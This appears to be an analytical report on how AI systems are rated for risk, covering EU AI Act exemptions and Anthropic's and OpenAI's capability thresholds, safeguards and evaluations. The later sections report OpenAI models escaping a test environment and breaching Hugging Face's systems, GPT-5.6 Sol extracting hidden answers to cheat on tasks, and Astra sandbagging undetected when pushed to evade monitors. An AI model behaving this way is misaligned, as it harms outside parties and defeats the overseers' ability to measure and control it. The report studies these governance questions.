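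Article 6(3) lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk tier if it poses no significant risk of harm. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It looks for patterns in past decisions, and does not replace or influence them without proper human review.
- It only prepares for an assessment.

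The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A tool that copies dates from job applications into a spreadsheet could probably qualify, but one that scores applicants' personalities could not.

The provider itself decides whether its system is exempt. It must write down its reasons before selling the system and show them to regulators on request. Regulators can overrule the decision, and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. But some exemptions depend on people reviewing the system's output properly, much as Boeing's rating depended on how pilots would respond, and a provider may not know how carefully its customers' staff review it.

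The provider must also register an exempt system in an EU database. In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping this requirement to reduce paperwork, but negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states kept it in their May 2026 agreement. Regulators can use the database to find systems to check, although registration does not show that an exemption is correct. Without registration, they could ask for a provider's reasons only if they already knew the system existed, which was the problem DHS had with the fertiliser plant in Texas.

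### How consistently companies can apply the categories

There is some evidence that honest providers will find it hard to rate their systems. In 2023 appliedAI, a German organisation that helps companies adopt AI, tried to classify 106 business systems under a draft of the Act. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as lower-risk, and could not decide on the other 40%, so the true high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

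That study measured one team's uncertainty, not how often different raters disagree, and the final Act has more detailed exemptions than the draft. But the practitioners in the 2026 study *Self-Service or Not?* also found classification difficult under the final law. The Commission missed its February 2026 deadline for publishing guidelines with practical examples.

### When a high-risk system changes

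A provider must reassess a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". A change counts as substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects whether the system meets the requirements. If another company makes such a change, it takes over the provider's duties, as does a company that turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool for choosing whom to hire.

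If a system keeps learning after release, its provider can describe the expected changes in advance, and those changes then do not count as substantial modifications. This avoids a new assessment after every update but makes the quality of the first one more important. A provider that described future changes too broadly could make a system much more powerful without assessing it again. Providers must also monitor their systems in use, which might reveal problems the original plan missed.

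The 2026 agreement also delayed the high-risk rules:

| Type of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay gives companies time to prepare, and the technical standards they need were late. It also leaves more systems outside the rules, because a system already on the market when the rules begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems used by public authorities have a later deadline. A company that sells a hiring tool in November 2027 could keep selling it without meeting the new rules, and would have a reason to describe each later change as minor.

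## Anthropic's capability thresholds, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic began publishing capability thresholds in September 2023, more than two years before California's SB 53 took effect. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic defines the thresholds, rates its own models against them and pays for the safeguards. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight times. It keeps a public log of the changes, so outsiders can compare each new threshold with the one it replaced.

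### The first design

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The second level covered the chatbots of the time. A model belonged in the third if it could substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had defined the second and third levels in detail but left the fourth and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need.

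Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. To get enough warning, it planned to test its models each time their effective compute grew fourfold, and every three months to catch improvements made after the main training. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more operations, so it grows fourfold if a developer doubles both the number of operations and the efficiency of its algorithms.

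The tests also had to include a safety margin. They were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below a threshold. A model that only just avoided the alarm could grow fourfold before its next test, and would then still be below the threshold by a factor of

6 / 4 = 1.5

In principle, Anthropic would always learn that a model was close to a capability threshold before the model crossed it, and the re-rating lag would be zero if the safeguards were ready. This depended on knowing how a model's dangerous abilities grow with compute.

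### Shortfalls in the first year

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed the policy. Its log of updates, Anthropic (2026), lists four shortfalls:

- It finished its most recent tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced some placeholder tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage may have required.
- Some tests lacked basic elicitation, meaning techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.
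- In one domain, the tests were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, so staff relied on observation and rough predictions.

Anthropic judged that none of these shortfalls posed more than minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but weak elicitation and a missing margin are more serious because both make under-rating more likely. A model that fails a dangerous task might have passed with a better prompt, and without a margin, a good result today is weak evidence about what the model can do three months later.

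Version 2.0 of the policy, published at the same time, extended the three-month interval to six. Anthropic said the shorter interval had forced staff to rush tests when they could have been improving them. The new version also dropped the sixfold margin because the science of testing was too immature to support a precise number. Staff instead had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold.

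Both reasons are plausible, and a careful test twice a year may well be better than a poor one every quarter. But the change doubled the longest wait between scheduled tests. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in an example elsewhere in Anthropic's policy, it grows by a factor of 1.7 in three months and 3 in six. The fourfold rule remained as a second trigger, which limited how much effective compute could grow between tests.

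### The precautionary upgrade of May 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level safeguards. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons, though it had not concluded that the model could do so. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of the time, the company could deploy a model only if the model was far enough below the thresholds or already had the safeguards for the next level. If Anthropic was unsure, it therefore had to add the safeguards or hold the model back.

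Anthropic had its safeguards ready on the day of release, whereas the FAA took more than eight years to put most of the controls for its newly high-rated systems in place. Anthropic had published its plans seven months earlier. They included filters that check prompts and answers in real time, slower monitoring of whole conversations, and a procedure for responding to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). The company later credited the policy with pushing it to build better filters, and said that the third level was affordable.

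The safeguards did not work perfectly. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's second report on its own risks, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the programs that do the filtering. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, and it raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". The model was in the right tier throughout, but one of that tier's main safeguards was incomplete for much of that time.

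Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also narrowed the third level's security standard, which protects a model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy. A footnote had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the people the standard had to stop. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all insiders working for a state, which Anthropic called a minor revision.

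Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The weapons threat comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak is more likely to cause that than a theft. Few employees would be capable of stealing a model. The threat from automated AI research at that level came from a model sabotaging work inside the company, which doesn't require a theft.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that Anthropic had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it. The timing supports that reading, although no public evidence shows that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. Anthropic's argument about jailbreaks is reasonable but incomplete, because an insider who leaked the weights online would also give many people a model without safeguards. Congress had at least changed the law before the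 Fed raised a boundary that Silicon Valley Bank was approaching. Anthropic needed only its own board's approval, so it is hard for outsiders to tell whether it changed the standard to correct it or for its own convenience.

### The 2026 rewrite

Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, changed the basis of the policy. Anthropic gave several reasons, including that its thresholds had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing such tests does not show that a model would help somebody build a weapon, so Anthropic could not argue strongly that the risk was high either. It called this the "zone of ambiguity".

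Better evidence takes longer to gather. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a real laboratory, and the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are available by the time such studies finish, so a sound year-long study can describe a model that few people still use. An annual dam inspection does not have this problem, because the valley below usually changes little before the engineer finishes the report.

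When Anthropic was unsure whether one of its models had crossed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. It had also hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but "we cannot rule it out" was a weak argument for action. The political climate had also shifted towards competition and growth. The safeguards for higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

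Anthropic split its policy into what it would do itself and what it thought the whole industry should do, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standards on its own. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company could have defined the fourth and fifth levels so that they were easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

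This is a serious argument, since a pause by one company would not remove the risk from its competitors' models. But the same argument applies to almost any costly safeguard in a competitive industry, and the old commitment was valuable mainly because it would have applied when keeping it was expensive. The new policy still promises a delay if Anthropic has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its serious competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either is true.

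Anthropic now sets goals for its own safeguards in a published Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its progress in public. It describes these goals as "nonbinding but publicly-declared". It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and some internal ones. These reports contain more information than the old policy required and let readers see gaps between the company's safeguards and its own recommendations. If Anthropic misses a goal, though, it faces embarrassment, whereas the old policy would have required it to hold back a model.

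### How the thresholds changed

The main changes to thresholds are below, using the changelog and the wordings in versions 3.0, 3.1 and 3.4.

| Version | Ability | Old threshold | New threshold | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Surviving and copying itself without human help | Reaching it triggers the third level | Reaching it triggers more tests and faster preparation | At the level first considered, the ability does not need third-level safeguards |
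| 2.1 (March 2025) | AI research | One threshold, for significantly advancing AI development | Two: fully automating entry-level research, and dramatically speeding up progress | To clarify which abilities need more than the third level |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | AI research | The two above | One: a model could achieve in one year what took two at the pace of 2018 to 2024 | Part of the general rewrite |
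| 3.1 (April 2026) | AI research | As above | Models could replace all research staff, or AI has doubled the rate of progress | Readers could take the old wording to mean doubling researchers' productivity |
| 3.3 (May 2026) | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helping expert teams cause damage far beyond COVID-19 | Replacing scarce specialists in work on weapons about as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | To track the danger better |
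| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI research | Twice the rate expected without AI's help | Also twice the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much | Steady or slowing progress should not count |

Version 3.2 changed no thresholds, but it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep Anthropic to its public mission, request outside reviews of the Risk Reports. The threshold for known weapons has stayed the same throughout version 3.

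Anthropic acknowledged that it had moved the autonomy threshold, saying it no longer thought the ability dangerous enough at the old level. For the novel weapons threshold, the amount of harm required fell from far beyond COVID-19 to comparable with it, which makes the threshold easier to reach, but the amount of help required rose. Under the old wording, a model only had to help an expert team significantly, while under the new wording it has to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, from design to deployment. A model that saved such a team months of work without replacing the specialist might have met the old threshold but not the new one. Anthropic said the revision tracks the danger better, but did not mention either change in its explanation.

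### Ruling out automated AI research

Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research more often than any other. It worries that models that speed up AI research could help build better models, which would speed up research further, until new dangers arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them.

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its new model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to explain in writing how it was controlling the danger of a model that pursued its own goals. It published such a report anyway, as it had promised for any model clearly stronger than its predecessor.

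Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped the entry-level threshold and kept only the higher one. The written analysis remained under a separate heading for models that could sabotage important work, so the change weakened the policy less than it might seem. But the policy lost its early warning point just as Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models had not reached that threshold. Anthropic conceded in version 3.0 that an earlier or more easily measured threshold might be sensible.

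Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) then explained what doubling the rate of progress means. Suppose that in a normal year compute triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective compute grows by

3 × 3 = 9

times. At double the rate, a company makes two years of progress in one, so effective compute grows by

9 × 9 = 81

times. This is much harder than doubling each researcher's output, because researchers also need computers to run their experiments on. Anthropic said that it had always meant the harder version. The new wording did add a second way to meet the threshold: models that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.

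Version 3.4 compares the pace of progress with the pace before AI helped much, not with the pace expected without AI. Suppose progress had been running at ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold, but AI kept it at ninefold. That is double the rate expected without AI, because two years at threefold also give ninefold progress. It would have met the first part of the version 3.1 test, but it does not meet the version 3.4 test, because progress is no faster than before. The July version also requires that continuing the trend "seems likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April version said "could".

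Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) made the threshold harder to meet. It gives a fair reason, which is that the threshold is meant to catch self-reinforcing progress, and steady progress is not yet self-reinforcing. It also says that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Still, Anthropic is the party being rated, and it made this change five weeks before it published a rating against the threshold.

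### METR's review of the first Risk Report

Anthropic asked METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review what the February Risk Report concluded about automated research. In its May review, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low, but found that the report's evidence did not establish this.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR thought the sample too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and had found in its own earlier research that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no", and had overlooked the possibility that AI might speed up research a great deal before it could do all of it. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but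 later evidence reassured it, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated a whole field.

Of the ratings in the cases so far, this one comes closest to being right for the wrong reasons. A public review of the February report did not appear until 8 May, and by then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview.

Tests were also becoming less useful, because a test that a model nearly always passes can't show how far the model is above the pass mark. In June METR (2026) tried the next model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit to the model's ability. Drawing on more than test scores, METR still judged the model unlikely to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices about what to measure in an open-ended task.

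### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company added to its products, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company said AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before because its best tests no longer distinguished between models.

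METR was allowed to read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

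The public statement matched the company's best guess, so it was not false. But a gap of 0.03 is not meaningful when the uncertainty is many times larger, and readers could not tell from the public wording how close the estimate was to the threshold. A power plant at 1,478 MW, proportionally as far below NERC's cut-off, is safely in the lower tier because engineers can measure its output far more precisely than anyone can measure the speed of AI research.

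On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. It also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which it described as an early warning. These findings are compatible because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

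### METR's estimate of the company's speed

METR published a second, larger study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff had spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment and did not try the unreleased models itself.

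Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Either 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The public part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index of general ability:

| Analysis | Speed compared with before October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times |
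| 95% range for the main estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raises an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9, so anyone who followed only public releases would have seen less acceleration. The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier progress was understated, or that its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

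METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase in speed, but called this guess substantially uncertain. It ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR gave the polls little weight. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait a week for the result.

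The threshold in version 3.4 asks for more than a total of about two. If progress is running at 1.9 times its old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be running at

1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

times the old rate, and AI has sped it up by a factor of

1.9 / 1.18 ≈ 1.6

On these central figures, Anthropic would fall short of doubling the rate it would have had without AI. Doubling it would require a total of about 2.7, near the top of METR's range. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained progress over at least three generations of models, but METR's comparison period may have included a slow stretch for Anthropic. A faster baseline would lower the ratio.

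Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the study, read the evidence differently. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, published the day after the study, that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The policy requires only that AI plausibly had a large share in the doubling, and METR's evidence easily meets that condition. The disagreement is mostly about how strictly to read the first part of the definition, even though Anthropic had rewritten the threshold twice to make it clearer.

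### A threshold for the company's pace

At the start of November, Anthropic told potential investors in the filing for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Later that month, it determined that it had met the threshold, based on the models it expected to have. The policy allowed this because the threshold's definition covers progress that the company observes or expects.

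Rating models by their expected capabilities removes most of the delay in re-rating, because Anthropic can in principle start preparing for a worrying model before that model exists. However, outsiders cannot test a model before its training is finished, so they have to trust the forecast.

The determination may seem to contradict the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model's abilities and risks. In its contribution to the card, METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on tasks with checkable answers, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. METR wrote this on 23 September, before finishing its larger study.

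Anthropic's threshold has two parts. The first is whether a model can replace all of the company's researchers, which Mythos 5.2 probably cannot do. The second is how fast the company as a whole is improving its models. A company can double that speed with models that still need people to choose the experiments, so Anthropic can cross the threshold without any single model having crossed it.

That creates a problem for the rest of the policy, which attaches duties to models. A model counts as "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the automated research threshold. If the company's overall pace crosses the threshold partly because of future models, the definition does not make clear which current models count. The pace can also fall below the threshold the next year, even though the models that produced it will be no less capable.

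### What the threshold requires

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. For its own part, the company promises to:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-resourced attackers
- keep records of all important AI development work inside the company, and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- test its models systematically for harmful tendencies
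- find jailbreaks better than the outsiders who take part in its reward programme for reporting them
- publish its progress, with a review by at least one independent expert

Anthropic had started some of this well before November. It had launched the security research projects by April, and METR's two reviews of Risk Reports were pilots for the outside review. When a determination changes little at the time it is made, the company may have prepared well, or it may have set the tier to match what it already planned to do.

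The recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. A developer at this threshold should be able to argue convincingly that neither a team backed by a leading state nor the developer's own employees, including the chief executive, could steal or misuse its models to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require the fourth of RAND's five security levels. Anthropic says it cannot promise to meet these standards alone, so the stricter safeguards in the table do not bind it.

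The duty to get outside review does become firmer. If a Risk Report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must get an independent reviewer to read the full text and comment publicly on whether the omissions were reasonable. Regular reports can still be six months apart. At the doubled pace in Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold in that time, which is more than the sixfold margin the company dropped in 2024. Anthropic narrows this gap by committing to publish a new analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

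Anthropic has already withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could state its main conclusions freely. The company said it wanted to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The missing material includes METR's analysis of what might slow the acceleration, which bears directly on whether the trend is likely to continue. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, accepted that the omissions made METR's work harder to check.

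Anthropic's reason is good if speeding up its competitors would be dangerous, but it would also suit a company that wanted to protect its lead. METR said that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full version and read it.

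## OpenAI's High and Critical levels, 2023 to 2026

Like Anthropic, OpenAI rates its own models against thresholds it wrote. Its policy, the Preparedness Framework, dates from December 2023. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the framework's top level, for cybersecurity. It released the model two days later.

### What the levels require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, covers abilities that could lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It has three tracked categories, each with two levels:

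| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without people, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal |
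| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Outperforms human research scientists, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

The last of these thresholds is a fivefold speed-up sustained for several months. Anthropic's threshold for AI research is a doubling, so a company could be well past it and still far short of OpenAI's, although the two use different baselines.

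A High model needs security controls during development and safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A Critical model needs such safeguards during development too, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical models, and for all three Critical levels the framework required it to halt further development until it had. OpenAI also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical.

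OpenAI runs automated tests before a deployment and can follow them with slower work such as expert trials. Its rules cover public releases and important agents that only its staff use. They cover a model still in development only if OpenAI forecasts that it could pose a severe risk at that stage.

A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews the results and recommends a rating and safeguards. The chief executive or a designee appoints the group, makes the final decision and can act without the group's advice. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside evaluators take part when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it.

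The staff who did the groundwork may have changed just before the Astra rating. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026 and split the work among existing teams. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI denies this, saying that the team still exists and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and self-improvement all report to its head of safety. Neither side disputes that separate people now handle biology and cybersecurity. This arrangement did not prevent OpenAI from issuing, about a week later, its most serious warning about a model so far.

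### The April 2025 revision

The 2023 version had four levels, and OpenAI said it would not release a model above medium, the second level. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revision the company would consider releasing a High model with suitable safeguards. This change is smaller than it sounds, because under the old rules OpenAI tested a model again with its safeguards on, and only the second score had to be medium or lower. The revision drops that second score, an approach OpenAI calls flawed, and rates the model's ability separately from its safeguards. This avoids the EPA's mistake of counting a backup in the rating, but release now depends on a judgment about whether the safeguards are good enough instead of a score with a fixed limit.

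OpenAI also removed the low and medium levels, which it said had no practical role, and stopped tracking persuasion, which it now handles through its usage rules. It moved several other abilities, including working for long periods without human direction, into "research categories" that have no High or Critical levels. The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the new text for including little about how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, and notes that OpenAI had not yet decided how to respond to Critical abilities.

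Under the most contested addition, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for a category if another developer releases a High or Critical model in that category without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

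There is some sense in this, because withholding a model does little good if attackers can already get an equivalent one. But being stronger than a competitor with almost no safeguards is easy. Small increases also add up if other companies reason in the same way. If four developers in turn each raised the overall risk by 5%, it would end up

1.05^4 ≈ 1.22

times as high, or 22% higher, though each could say that its own contribution was small. OpenAI did not use this clause for Astra. It argued that Astra's safeguards were good enough on their own.

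### High ratings for biology and cybersecurity

In June 2025 OpenAI said its models were approaching the High level for biology, and described the safeguards it was preparing. The next month it released ChatGPT agent, a system that can operate a computer for its user, as its first High model for biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, so this was a precautionary upgrade, like Anthropic's two months earlier.

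OpenAI gave its first High rating for cybersecurity in February 2026, to the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required against misalignment, the danger that a model acts against its developer's wishes. OpenAI denied this. The group argued that OpenAI had also broken California's SB 53, which requires developers to follow their published frameworks.

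The framework's text gave each side some support. Its list of safeguards for High cybersecurity includes protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. But the accompanying risk description refers to cyber ability "in conjunction with" the ability to work for long periods without direction. OpenAI said it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model had both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the ability to work that way. On that reading, a required safeguard depends on an ability for which the framework sets no High or Critical threshold, which leaves the company a great deal of discretion.

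OpenAI also rated its next important model for cybersecurity, GPT-5.6 Sol, High. In June 2026, at the US government's request, it first offered Sol only to a small vetted group, according to Mascellino's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.6 Sol Cybersecurity Model, Restricts Early Access* (2026).

### The Hugging Face incident

That summer, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and then systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

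*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) describes the model that escaped as unreleased. OpenAI says the model was not Astra. Since Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the escaped model was High at most and may not have had a formal rating yet.

The High tier's safeguards did not clearly cover this kind of use. The misuse safeguards apply to external deployment and the misalignment safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, but this was a test. OpenAI had also reduced the safeguards on purpose. The framework calls for testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to find out what an attacker could get from it. Testing a model to determine its tier can therefore be one of the most dangerous things a developer does with it.

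OpenAI believes that its ordinary production safeguards, which were not in place, would have prevented the incident. It also was not monitoring the model because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated the model's capabilities. In effect, OpenAI relied on an informal low rating of the model to decide how carefully to run the test that would have corrected that rating.

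### Astra's move to Critical

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical, and paused internal uses of Astra that lacked the new controls |
| 18 August | Said many uses were still on hold, along with its largest planned training run, and promised to revise the framework |
| 28 August | Restarted the large training run under new security rules |
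| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity functions restricted |

OpenAI published *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) the morning after reaching its first conclusion, based on tests from the previous few days. The new controls included isolated test environments, restricted network access and encrypted model weights. OpenAI also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* stressed that the rating was still preliminary, but the stricter internal rules applied immediately.

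After the warning, OpenAI's internal re-rating lag was close to zero because the company paused whatever did not yet meet the new standard. Another 25 days passed before it confirmed the rating, and 27 before the release. The public did not have Astra during that time, so the delay exposed people to much less risk than it would have after a release.

The lag before 7 August is harder to measure. Astra may have passed the boundary days or weeks before anyone ran the right test, and OpenAI was already training and testing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that monitoring had concentrated on staff use of frontier models and the main reinforcement learning runs, and had not covered every training run or other use in which a model had access to tools. OpenAI did not say how much of Astra's early use went unmonitored.

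Some of the delay to Astra was due to the Hugging Face incident rather than the rating. OpenAI paused certain training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the incident to strengthen its research systems. The effects of the incident and the rating are hard to separate because both led to tighter isolation and more monitoring. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which gives a company that rates its own models a reason to keep them in the lower tier.

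The evidence for the Critical rating was strong but not unanimous. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a public test of attack skills. The company worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from recent flaws, and Astra again did far better than Sol. Experts also watched Astra find previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turn them into working attacks.

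Irregular's outside evaluation was more reserved. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The Critical level requires success against "hardened" systems, a term the framework does not define precisely. If the rating was wrong, it was too cautious.

### Why a test can rate a model too low

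An AI agent works by producing text, including its reasoning and commands. Testers limit how much it may produce, usually by setting a maximum number of tokens. If the agent reaches the limit before it finishes, the attempt counts as a failure, even if the agent would have succeeded with a higher limit.

*More compute, more capability*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows how much a test's token budget can affect its result. One of the institute's simulated company networks would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model it tested could finish the task with a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that capped its test at 10 million would have recorded a failure for every model, including those that could succeed with a larger budget.

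AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would take. An hour's work costs an agent millions of tokens and a week's work can cost billions, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest and hardest tasks first. These are also the tasks that matter most for a top tier. To compare models, AISI estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each could complete 80% of the time:

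| Model | Budget of 2.5 million tokens | Budget of 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One recent frontier model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| The most capable models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |

Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, as it can in programming and cybersecurity. On a set of health questions, every model's performance levelled off within its usual token budget.

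The budget also affects how fast abilities seem to grow. With the smaller one, AISI had estimated that the length of cyber task models could manage doubled every 4.7 months. With the larger one, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. Even at the slower rate, the task length would have grown over the 16 months between the revised framework and the Astra warning by a factor of

2^(16 / 4.7) ≈ 11

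OpenAI had promised to review the framework at least once a year, which is slow compared with that pace. However, risk does not rise in proportion to task length.

OpenAI's framework allows for some of this. In it, OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do and tells staff to use the strongest settings, but sets no minimum budget.

More tokens would not fix every problem. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on software tasks more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same setup, for example by extracting hidden answers. The score depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts. Counting them as failures could hide real ability, but counting them as successes would credit the model with work it had not done.

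A model might also underperform deliberately, which is known as sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade their monitors. OpenAI's tests for Astra's rating showed no sign of this, and a model that reached the top tier can hardly have hidden much. Sandbagging is a bigger concern for a model that scores just below a threshold.

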